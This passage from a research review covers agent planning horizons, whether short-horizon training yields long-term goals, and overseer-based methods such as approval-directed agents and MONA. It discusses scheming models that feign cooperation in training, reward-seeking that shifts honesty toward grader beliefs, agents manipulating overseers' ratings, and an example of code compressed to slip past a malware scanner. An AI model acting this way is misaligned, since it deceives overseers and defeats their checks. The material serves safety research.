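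| Plan all nine steps | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-designed score, no planning | 2.0% | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| Learned score, no planning | 2.0% | 10.1% | 5.7% |

When the same memories were always useful, search depth made no difference. When the useful memories changed, the best plan was to store some before they were needed, which brought no immediate reward. A second step of planning removed more than half the loss. Two more steps helped only a little, presumably because many of the changes were still too far ahead.

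The learned score did slightly better than planning four steps ahead, without simulating anything. Kang and colleagues attribute this to learning which memories will matter later. However, the two approaches differ in both the score and the method of choosing. A hand-designed formula, based on signals such as how recent a memory is and how much it overlaps with the question, came within about one percentage point of the learned score. So most of the improvement over one-step planning didn't depend on learning.

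The learned score had a larger advantage on LoCoMo, a full-sized benchmark of long conversations generated by language models and edited by people. With room for 128 tokens, it kept 56% of the evidence needed to answer questions, compared with 40% for the formula. But its training labels recorded only whether a memory supported the answer to the current question, so its advantage may have come from recognising what was relevant now rather than predicting what would be relevant later.

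### Writing one step or the whole plan

A language model can write an entire plan before it acts, or write one step at a time. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on questions that required several calls to search tools or databases. The single-step agent made one call, read the result and then chose the next. The full-horizon agent wrote all the calls in advance and replanned only if a call failed. Both had the same tools, examples and limits on calls and retries, and their prompts differed only in whether they asked for one action or the whole plan.

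The single-step and full-horizon agents differed in accuracy by less than four percentage points in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered four models on five sets of questions. In the other three, Gemini-3-Flash did 15 and 17 points worse with single steps on two of the sets, and Qwen3-235B did 10 points better with single steps on another. The full-horizon agent always needed fewer input tokens. For one combination of model and question set, the single-step agent used 4.7 times as many.

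Gemini-3-Flash did much worse on two sets because the single-step version often repeated a call with exactly the same arguments. It did this on 29% and 36% of the questions, compared with 2% and 0% for the full-horizon version. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the rest of the plan after a failure makes the model more likely to change its approach.

Longer chains of dependent calls reduced accuracy for both methods, but they hurt the single-step agent, which writes one call at a time, significantly more in only 2 of 12 statistical tests. Each test covered one model on one group of questions. If writing one call at a time made agents short-sighted, their disadvantage should grow with the number of calls that depend on earlier ones.

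An agent that writes one call at a time can still think further ahead. In one transcript, a single-step agent was asked which of two film directors was also a writer and producer. Before its first search, it noted that it would look up both directors and compare the results. The instruction to plan one step at a time limited what the model wrote, but not necessarily how far ahead it planned internally.

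The experiment also varied how often the agent read new results. A further test could separate this from plan length by having the agent write a full plan, carry out only the first call and then plan again, as FLARE does after its tree search.

These results don't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that greedy agents often fell into traps on two of the same question sets, WebQSP and GrailQA. Wang and colleagues' greedy agent chose the move with the highest step-wise score, whereas Otani and colleagues used no step-wise evaluator, so their single-step agents could choose a call because of where it would lead.

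### Predicting the outcome of each action

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, added prediction and scoring to a language-model agent. At each step, the language model proposes up to eight actions, and a *world model*, here also a language model, predicts the next observation after each one. An evaluator then gives each action a cost C between 0 and 100 based on expected progress and risk. Each action's weight is proportional to exp(−C/λ), so a larger λ makes the costs matter less. In a final call, the language model receives the predictions and weights and chooses either a proposed action or a new one.

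With the model Gemma-4-26B-A4B, this system completed 65.7% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 20.1% for ReAct, a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. The two systems differ in several components at once, since the new one makes predictions, scores them, remembers past experience and uses more model calls. It took 6.7 seconds per step, while ReAct took 0.5.

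The researchers also varied some of these parts separately. With only one candidate action, the system completed 60.4% of the tasks, even though the evaluator had nothing to rank. Going from one candidate to eight added 5.3 percentage points, or about 7 of the 134 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two candidates did slightly worse than one. Without memory of past experience, the system completed 56.7%, so neither memory nor the number of candidates accounts for most of its advantage over ReAct.

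Raising λ from 10 to 50, which reduces the influence of the costs, had a clearer effect. If one action has a cost of 10 and another has a cost of 40, the first gets about 20 times the weight of the second when λ is 10 (e³ is about 20), but only about 1.8 times when λ is 50. This change alone lowered the success rate on ALFWorld from 65.7% to 53.7%, which suggests that the evaluator's preferences mattered there. It made almost no difference on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

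Lu and colleagues also derive a bound that separates the sources of error in a single decision. Compared with the best available action, the chosen action's expected cost is higher by at most

coverage gap + selection gap + 2ε + λ ln N.

The coverage gap is how much worse the generator's best proposal is than the best available action. The selection gap is the difference between the final choice and the weighted average of the proposals. ε is the evaluator's largest error, and N is the number of proposals. With λ = 10 and N = 8, the last term is about 21 on a scale of 100, so the guarantee is weak. The guarantee is also relative to an ideal version of the same cost, so if that cost leaves out distant consequences, a small error doesn't mean the decision is good in the long run.

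None of these experiments varied search depth, because the world model always predicted a single observation. The evaluator could still favour preparatory actions. One ScienceWorld task required the agent to "focus" on an object before picking it up, a rule contained in the agent's memory of past experience. The evaluator gave focusing a lower cost than picking the object up immediately. Once the agent had focused, the cost of picking it up fell from 40 to 10. As with CG-Plan, the foresight came from the score, although this is only one example.

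### A long-term score used in training

An evaluator can also shape behaviour through training alone. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization*, Xia, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play six-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, first on expert play and then with reinforcement learning. The rewards came from a separate model that predicted the long-term value of each action. During play, the language model chose its actions without search or a separate evaluator.

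The full method earned 15.8 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of poker's two compulsory bets). Replacing the long-term score with a reward for winning or losing cut earnings to 6.8 big blinds but barely changed the win rate, which went from 22% to 21%. Only the reward differed between the two versions, so this is a better comparison than most.

However, the win-or-loss reward differs from the other reward in more than its horizon. It already depends on how the hand ends, but it is the same whether the player wins a few chips or a huge pot. Ignoring the size of the pot may explain some of the difference in earnings. A reward equal to the chips won in each hand would be a better test of whether looking beyond the current hand helps.

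The trained agent did accept immediate losses. A shallow evaluator assigned a negative short-term expected value to 12.8% of its actions, compared with 4.1% before reinforcement learning. Of these apparent sacrifices, 61% led to a positive long-term return. This is close to our definition of long-horizon behaviour. But Xia and colleagues give no corresponding figure for the agent trained on wins and losses, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the long-term score.

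The size of the effect is also uncertain. Another comparison in the same paper lists the full learning method at 6.3 big blinds per 100 hands instead of 15.8, with no explanation for the difference. The results have no error bars, even though luck can strongly affect poker winnings over the 10,000 hands used.

The researchers also trained a model to play competitive Pokémon. Its win rate against GPT-4o rose from 40% to 61% after training on expert games, and to 70% after reinforcement learning with the long-term score. In one 101-turn battle, the agent kept a weakened Pokémon in play to paralyse its opponents, lost it, and won with the rest of its team. The researchers did not compare this training with reinforcement learning on wins and losses in Pokémon, so further training with either reward could have produced the last nine points.

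### Why an agent might fail at a long task

An agent can do badly over a long period without being short-sighted. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), language-model agents run a simulated software company for 500 days. Each agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and is scored on the cash it has at the end. It sets prices, buys advertising and pays for research, and the revenue from these decisions can arrive weeks after the costs.

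Only three of 16 models finished any of their three runs with more cash than they started with. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, both times around day 190.

Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation from 500 days to 50 and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period, but none of the models they tested finished above its starting cash. The shorter simulation should have helped if planning over 500 days were the only problem. They conclude that most models are also weak at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. Their conclusion depends on whether a company with no customers can make a profit in 50 days, which isn't obvious when revenue arrives so late.

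Other changes to the experiment support their conclusion more strongly. Removing the company's competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though it still had to run the company for 500 days. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when the researchers ran them in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day. Some of the weakest models spent less of their advertising budget on the most effective channel than if they had chosen at random. These agents had trouble adapting to competition, gathering information and continuing to work on the task, none of which requires looking especially far ahead.

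Foresight probably still helped. In the early weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 predicted their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three weaker models did. But the two groups differed in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of the stronger models' success came from better forecasts.

A simple set of rules did better than every model, finishing with $15.8 million. The rules kept prices fixed, focused on a few customer groups and adjusted computing capacity to recent use, without looking ahead. The researchers had chosen the settings by testing many versions in the simulation, so the rules already reflected what worked over the long term.

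### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the *time horizon*, which is easy to confuse with planning depth. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests AI models on the same tasks. It fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people take, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model plans two hours ahead or works for two hours.

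Greater reliability can increase the time horizon even if the agent looks no further ahead. Suppose every task is a series of steps that each take a person one minute, and any mistake ruins the task. If the agent gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of completing n steps is qⁿ. The 50% time horizon is then

ln 2 / (−ln q) minutes.

If a task consists of one-minute steps that fail independently, and any failure ruins the task, an agent's time horizon can be defined as the task length it completes half the time. At 99% reliability per step, this is about 69 minutes. At 99.5%, it is about 138 minutes. Halving the error rate doubles the time horizon, even if the agent is only following a checklist and considering the next item.

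A short task can also require deep planning. A strong chess player might need only two minutes to solve a problem that requires looking ten moves ahead. A program that reliably solved such problems would have considerable planning depth, even though each problem would count as a two-minute task.

Better planning could still raise a model's METR time horizon, because longer tasks give early mistakes more chances to cause trouble later. To isolate that effect, researchers would need tasks that take people equally long but differ in the delay between a decision and its consequences.

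## Can short-horizon training give a model long-horizon aims?

Training that credits each action only with its immediate reward does not directly encourage a model to pursue later rewards. A model could still come to pursue them if another part of the process selects for that, or if the model learns a goal with no time limit. Researchers have observed the effect of selection in very small learners, but the case for goals that outlast training rests mostly on argument.

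### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test to find out whether learners with a discount factor (γ) of 0 really ignore the future. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs it half a point now and adds one point to its next reward, so each reward depends on its last two choices:

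| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more on the current step, whatever it did on the previous one. But an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. A learner with a discount factor (γ) of 0 should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

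Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cooperate *hidden* as long as the learner doesn't act on it. They were concerned about learners that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs, a change they call auto-induced distributional shift. For example, a recommender could raise its accuracy by making its users more predictable.

The basic learner had one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. It learned with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely when high rewards follow it. With γ at 0, it almost always learned to defect.

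The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. γ was still 0 for each learner, and the outer loop compared learners only by their reward at the last step before the copying. Even so, large populations often ended up cooperating, especially when the copying was frequent.

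In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so 0 was the best guess for both. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one, the other became perfectly predictable at the next step. Learners almost never used this strategy after ordinary training, but often did after population-based training with many learners.

### Selecting actions and selecting learners

The game's rewards show why an outer loop can reverse the result. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p at each step. Its expected reward is

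(probability that it cooperated last time) − p/2 − 1/2.

Training with γ = 0 treats the first term as fixed, because the current action can't change it. Raising p then only lowers the reward, so training pushes p down. But if the learner has used the same p for a while, the first term is also p, and the average reward is (p − 1)/2, which rises with p. Selecting whole learners by average reward therefore pushes p up, even though the reward function is the same.

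To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over the last T steps. The learners cooperated only when T was more than 1, as the explanation predicts. However, population-based training had produced cooperation even when it copied learners after every step, so a longer time scale can't be the only cause.

The researchers illustrate a second mechanism with five learners that all cooperate until learner 1 suddenly defects. The outer loop copies the best learner over the worst after each step, and there is no other training. They describe the first two steps, but it helps to follow the example further:

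| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 replaces 1, with no effect |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces 1, with no effect |
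| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces 2 |

After step 5, all five cooperate again. The outer loop compares only single rewards, but each reward depends partly on what the learner did the step before. A learner that is cooperating now usually cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to score better.

This correlation can also mislead a single learner with no outer loop. With γ at 0, Q-learning estimates the value of each action as the average immediate reward it has earned. While the agent is cooperating, an occasional random defection earns 0.5, so the estimate for defecting rises. Once it overtakes the estimate for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly. The first of these defections earns 0.5 and the rest earn −0.5, so the estimate for defecting can fall until cooperating looks better again.

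Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and the effect persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. But the researchers had given the agent a made-up memory of losing half a point by defecting twice in a row, and had set the game as if it had just cooperated. Without such an artificial start, it always learned to defect.

Research on algorithmic collusion, in which learning algorithms that should compete end up cooperating, has found related effects. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes pairs of independent Q-learners whose estimates rise and fall together, which sustains cooperation. In simulations from *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation in part of the range tested, so horizon length still mattered. Neither paper replicates Krueger and colleagues' test,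 because the learners play against each other instead of their past selves.

None of these learners had anything we could reasonably call a long-term aim. A policy that consists of one probability can't represent the next reward, let alone have it as a goal. Population-based training produced learners that gave up immediate reward and did better later, but this behaviour came from the selection process rather than from foresight in the learners. The Q-learner's estimates for the two actions were about equal, so they didn't even reflect the reward it was giving up.

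### Swapping contexts

Krueger and colleagues propose a fix called *context swapping*, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then passes the extra point to the next learner in that copy, a competitor. In the five-learner example, learner 1's defection would now spread, because the next learner in its copy would get −1 and fall to the bottom of the ranking.

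Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its original level in both tests, and none of the Q-learners cooperated most of the time. The exception was a population of only ten learners with selection at every step, where cooperation still reached 20% in some cases. The method works best when there are more learners than steps between selections, because then no learner returns to an earlier copy before the outer loop evaluates it.

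The fix failed in a simulation of a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in that type of article, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. When the researchers used population-based training to select recommenders for accuracy, accuracy improved faster, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Once accuracy passed 60%, these recommenders caused larger changes than ordinary ones of the same accuracy. Swapping recommenders between copies of the simulation made no significant difference to these changes. The researchers believe swapping doesn't suit this environment because the user populations in the copies drift apart and need different recommendations.

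In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the recommender simulation with 100 random seeds. Swapping slowed learning and reduced the drift in preferences at first, but it eventually improved accuracy and led to more drift. They also point out that swapping only weakens the incentive to influence users, because each learner periodically returns to the same copy.

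Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, since the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. A change in users' preferences therefore doesn't by itself show that a recommender has learned to cause it. The experiment supports the original finding that swapping doesn't work well here, but it doesn't retest whether the outer loop caused the extra drift.

Ordinary AI development has outer loops too, because engineers try several training setups and keep the ones that work best. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), a collection of arguments for why an AI might start to care about what happens after training, makes this point but describes the selection as fairly weak and leaves open whether it could produce long-term behaviour. The limit on best-of-n selection applies here, so keeping the best of 20 trained models can make a trait at most 20 times as likely as it was among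 the candidates. Repeated selection could have a larger effect, as could a recommender that learns from its own records.

### Goals that outlast the episode

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers much more capable models, which have goals and may understand that they are in training. Carlsmith defines the episode as the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. A model might still acquire a goal that extends beyond the episode. He worries that such a model would cooperate during training to keep its goal and pursue it later.

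One argument for expecting long-horizon goals is that goals don't usually have a time limit. If we train a model to collect gold coins, "get gold coins" may earn as much reward as "get gold coins before this episode ends". A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may still have the goal of solving it after the five minutes are up. *Non-myopia stories* adds that a goal without an end date is simpler to specify. It may be simpler to state in English, but that is little evidence that it's simpler for a neural network to learn.

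Carlsmith also doubts that a model's sense of time will match ours. Training might teach a model to finish a task within 100 clicks or a certain number of simulated steps. In the real world, those limits may not correspond to any definite amount of calendar time, so the model's goal could extend beyond the episode even if the model still thinks about it in the same way.

The model could also arrive at a long-term goal by reflecting. It might begin with a mix of habits and impulses that favour coins, try to make sense of them, and conclude that it wants as many coins as possible over all time. Some people have arrived at very long-term goals by reflecting on ethics. Carlsmith gives this comparison limited weight, because many people never reflect in this way, and those who do often still choose short-term goals.

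Training doesn't reward a model for caring about what happens after the episode, and it penalises the model if that concern lowers its reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to work on a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The letter might improve the chances of an eventual solution, but training would penalise the model for not working on the problem.

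Developers can also make the conflict explicit by offering the model fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and training it not to accept. This is most useful before the model understands its situation. Once it does, a model that wants coins over all time may refuse the offer because it expects refusing to protect its goal, so its refusals no longer show that its goal ends with the episode.

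### Could training lengthen a goal?

Carlsmith discusses another possibility, in which training extends the time horizon of a model's goal because the longer-term goal makes the model behave better during training. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of a model that wants blue stamps but is rewarded for stamps of any colour, so its preference for blue lowers its reward. If it came to care about blue stamps far into the future, it might collect every colour for now so that training would not change its preference. Its reward would then go up even though its goal was still wrong.

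Training could instead extend the model's goal to cover all stamps, which would also raise its reward. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that this might be an easier change than correcting the goal, especially if the intended goal is complicated. But gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a model in many small steps, so it can generally extend the goal this way only if there is a path of small changes that each raise reward.

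Carlsmith isn't sure that such a path exists. Caring about blue stamps over a slightly longer period may give the model no reason to collect red ones, particularly if training could still change the model within that period. He compares this to trying to make someone who mostly wants to see his family soon care about the distant future by slightly adjusting the connections in his brain. On the other hand, people have been wrong about what small improvements can achieve, as when they argued that eyes could not evolve, and a large network has an enormous number of possible paths. The process would be easier if the model already had a weak long-term motive, because training would only have to strengthen it.

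### Longer episodes and long tasks

Training on longer episodes increases the range of consequences a model has reason to consider, but it doesn't remove the limit. In Carlsmith's example of a month-long episode, training could penalise the model for ignoring what happens three weeks later, but not for ignoring what happens in a trillion years. The basic argument against expecting goals that extend beyond the episode therefore applies equally to episodes of five minutes and a month.

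He still thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model with more practice at thinking about distant consequences may need to change less before it starts acting for the sake of even more distant ones. He also suspects that a model that cares about the next month is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one that cares about the next five minutes, but he calls this intuition "very hazy".

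For tasks that take a year, developers can't wait to see the result of every training attempt. They could instead reward short-term behaviour when it seems likely to lead to the desired result. The model might learn to care about the result itself, or only about the developers' assessment. If it learns a long-term goal, the developers may not know which one. Carlsmith gives the example of a model whose actions look likely to make a company successful in three years, though nobody can yet tell whether they will also cause serious harm.

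*Non-myopia stories* discusses a model that adds features to a program and gets a reward based on a programmer's guess at how many users each feature will attract. The post says that if the model learns to predict future users, it has acquired a long-term goal. This doesn't follow, because the model may be predicting users only in order to predict the programmer's guess. To test which goal it has, we could tell the model that the programmer had overlooked a problem with a feature, and that this problem would drive users away next year. A model aiming for more users would then avoid the feature, while one aiming for a high reward would still add it.

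Carlsmith argues that much useful work doesn't require a model with long-term goals. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, and can recognise a good next step but not think of one. A model that cares only about immediate approval could help the person reach that goal by proposing one good step after another. But he expects developers to face strong pressure to give models long-term goals. Even safety training may give models such goals, since developers want a model to refuse to help build a bomb that won't go off for ten years.

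### Refusing the button for short-term reasons

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button gives an agent +1 reward now and −10 in the next episode. Xu and Hubinger describe several ways an agent that cares only about its current reward could decide not to press it, even though it apparently should.

Suppose the agent believes that earlier versions of itself reason exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor presumably pressed too, and its reward is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor presumably refrained, and its reward is 0. Refraining looks 9 points better, even though the agent can't affect what its predecessor did. This reasoning is called *superrationality*.

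The predecessor doesn't have to be an exact copy. Let d be the probability the agent assigns to its predecessor having pressed if it presses itself, minus the probability it assigns if it refrains. The agent expects pressing to gain it 1 point and lose it 10d points, so it refrains if d is above 0.1. An agent that considers only what its action causes will ignore this correlation and press. Xu and Hubinger therefore discuss giving agents a decision theory that rules out superrational reasoning.

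*Non-myopia stories* argues that short-horizon training should discourage superrational cooperation, because cooperating lowers the reward that training credits to the action. This protection disappears once training ends, or if cooperating somehow raises the current reward. A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* says that training that selects individual actions should favour defecting, but training that selects whole policies could favour cooperation. Krueger and colleagues' experiment draws the same distinction.

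The agent might also refrain because it doesn't know which time step it is at. In this variant, pressing the button gives −10 to all agents at time steps after 1,000. If the agent assigns probability q to already being past step 1,000, pressing has an expected reward of 1 − 10q, so it refrains if q is more than 10%. The agent still considers only its reward at the current step, but that step may be one that gets the penalty.

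This calculation assumes that pressing after step 1,000 lowers an agent's own reward. If only presses before step 1,000 counted, a late agent couldn't avoid the penalty by refraining, so it would have a reason to refrain only if it also believed that earlier agents chose as it did.

Xu and Hubinger give a second example of uncertainty that leads a selfish agent to cooperate. Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma in which there is a 50% chance that their actions will be swapped, so each expects to receive the average of the two players' rewards. In their example, this average is 1 if both try to cooperate, 0.5 if only one does, and −1 if neither does. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does, even for an agent that cares about neither the other player nor the future.

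A stranger variant has two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent 1 point. DEFERENCE takes 1 point from the agent and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. The agent might suspect that it is in a simulation run by its predecessor, which will let it exist only if it would choose DEFERENCE. This argument works only if the predecessor can predict its successor's choice, the successor treats that choice as determining the prediction, and the successor values existing enough to give up a point for it.

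Finally, the agent may have an immediate goal other than reward, such as not pressing the button. A more worrying immediate goal is doing well in training. Xu and Hubinger think training is unlikely to produce this goal, because it seems more complicated than most reasonable training objectives and they don't expect a series of changes to lead there with each one improving performance.

These are arguments about how an agent could reason, and Xu and Hubinger report no experiments with the button. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* proposes training a language model on Krueger and colleagues' game, which would be one way to look for similar behaviour. However, a capable model might recognise the game, especially since the original paper is probably in its training data, and behave differently as a result.

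### Rewards from outside the training process

People often assume that a model that wants only reward will respond only to whoever controls its training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* questions this. By fitness-seekers, Redwood, an AI safety organisation, means models that pursue reward, deployment or something similar, and it suggests that they might respond to remote incentives from people or AIs who never gain access to the project that built them. A post from February 2026 takes the same question as its title, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*

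Suppose the developers give a model 1 point for pressing a button, and an outsider promises it 20 points next year for refraining. If the model thinks there is a 10% chance that the outsider will keep the promise, refraining is worth 2 points in expectation. A model that wants high reward by the end of the episode will ignore the offer, but a model that wants its actions to earn high reward, whenever the reward arrives, will accept it. The two models behave identically in training if every reward arrives before the episode ends, so training may again produce a goal with no time limit.

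The outsider could instead promise to run many copies of the model in situations that look just like its training, and to immediately reward the copies that refrain. A model that couldn't tell whether it was one of these copies might then refrain even if it cared only about its current reward. The comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* lists this kind of influence as a remaining concern, because training may apply little or no pressure against it.

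A model's preferences about reward can also have different horizons. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that models that seek the return on a single action might be less likely to try to take over than models that seek reward over a whole episode, while being just as useful in typical cases. Redwood also describes how long-term goals could appear after training. A deployed model might form an ambitious goal once, perhaps because of an ambitious task, and the goal could then spread to other instances through persistent memory or shared context.

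### What recent experiments measure

There is experimental evidence that training can make models more responsive to what they believe earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. At each stage, they trained two copies of the model on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, graders rewarded a certain style of code while another authority, such as the user, preferred the alternative. The other set reversed these preferences.

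The researchers measured how much more often the model used a style when it believed the grader preferred that style. For example, if the model used it 80% of the time with one set of documents and 30% with the other, the difference would be 50 percentage points. This difference tended to grow during reinforcement learning. It stayed close to zero when the documents described a disagreement between two other authorities.

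Honesty showed a similar pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its task. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had early on.

The researchers checked their method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. The difference on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

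None of this shows that the models cared about anything after the episode. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect another goal. Only the second kind needs a longer horizon. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by researchers involved in the study, describes that kind of model as pleasing its overseers now so that it can accomplish something else later.

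The same method could test for this more directly. Researchers could train one copy to believe that high scores protect a model from later changes, and another to believe that scores have no effect on what happens afterwards. Both copies would have the same beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the first copy tried harder to please the grader, that would suggest it gave some weight to what happened after the episode.

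## Can an overseer's foresight safely replace the agent's own?

A developer who worries about an agent's long-term planning could train the agent to care only about the current step, and have an overseer judge which steps are worth taking. For example, an agent holding a seed would plant it because a gardener approves of planting. Developers hope that such an agent won't carry out plans its overseer doesn't understand, since it isn't rewarded for their results. But the overseer then has to foresee the consequences of each action, and may get them wrong.

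### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed such an agent in 2014, in the essay that became *Approval directed agents* on the technical explanation website Arbital. A human, Hugh, oversees an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rates actions by the consequences he expects, so Arthur's choices can serve long-term aims even though Arthur only maximises the rating of the present action.

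Arthur, the agent, takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, the overseer, so its decisions are limited by whichever of them judges actions less well. In chess, a move that is strong for reasons Hugh can't see gets a low rating. Hugh still benefits, because he doesn't have to rate most actions himself. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate them after hours of thought, which is more time than Hugh could spend on every real decision. Hugh could also rate smaller choices, such as which lines of play a chess program should explore. Christiano argues that many well-judged small choices could add up to a system much smarter than Hugh.

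He also expects flawed approval to do less harm than a flawed goal. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the problem. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur just does a poor job, and people will soon notice unless Hugh approves of actions that hide it.

However, the overseer's ratings should reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, staying put 0.995 and a collapse 0, driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, but Arthur stays put because that now rates higher. Hugh could also give a bad rating to any crossing that Arthur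 doesn't know to be safe.

Hugh will need help to oversee an agent smarter than himself. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* suggests that a weak agent could oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for a long time, and that the smarter one could then oversee the next. Hugh could consult Arthur while rating Arthur's proposals. This depends on each overseer catching the mistakes of the agent it oversees, because any it misses will carry over when that agent becomes the next overseer.

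Christiano thought the most important open question was whether an intelligent approval-directed agent would have internal goals anyway. For example, the agent, Arthur, might do calculations with the goal of predicting his overseer, Hugh, well. Christiano suggested choosing those calculations by Hugh's approval too.

### Ratings the agent can influence

Arthur compares the ratings that different actions would get in the same situation. That isn't the same as rewarding the agent with whatever rating its action receives, because an action may change how Hugh rates things. In an example of Christiano's, action X raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If his usual ratings are 0.5 for X and 0.6 for Y, we get:

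| Action taken | Hugh's rating of X | Hugh's rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If the agent's reward is the rating of the action it took, X earns 0.7 and Y earns 0.6, so the agent learns to influence Hugh. Arthur instead compares the two ratings within a row and chooses Y.

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues based a training method on this kind of separation in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). The agent picks two actions independently, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. If it carries out X half the time, X's average rating is 0.6 and Y's is 0.7, so training favours Y. Decoupling removes the reward for influencing Hugh through the action taken, but if Hugh is wrong about Y, the agent still learns his mistake.

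Farquhar and colleagues consider decoupled approval similar to their own method because both guide long-term behaviour with something other than the agent's future reward, but they say decoupled approval relies on stronger assumptions.

### The MONA objective

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a method for preventing *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the agent needs at least two steps to earn the high reward, and no single step is enough by itself.

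The ordinary objective is to choose the action with the highest

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards, discounted by γ.

MONA keeps the immediate reward and replaces the rest:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It may come from a formula, a model of human preferences, or a research team that spends weeks on it, but not from observing the action's consequences.

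Suppose developers train an agent to make money online, and it discovers that it can send people ransomware. The developers scan its outgoing code for malicious programs. Ordinary training will reinforce compressing the code if the compressed code gets past the scanner and makes money. Under MONA, the overseer has no reason to rate compressed code more highly, even if they have never considered that the agent could evade the scanner. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim that MONA can prevent multi-step hacks that nobody can detect.

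If approval equals the optimal value function, the agent behaves optimally, as Bellman's equation implies. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals a fallible expert's value function, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose an expert always sells seeds but would water one already planted. The expert would get 10 coins from a planted seed, so planting receives an approval of 10 and the agent plants, while an agent that imitated the expert would sell. If the expert would instead let a planted seed die, planting receives an approval of 0 and the agent sells. The agent can choose better than the expert does, but it relies on the expert's idea of what will happen next.

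### What the theorem on incentives covers

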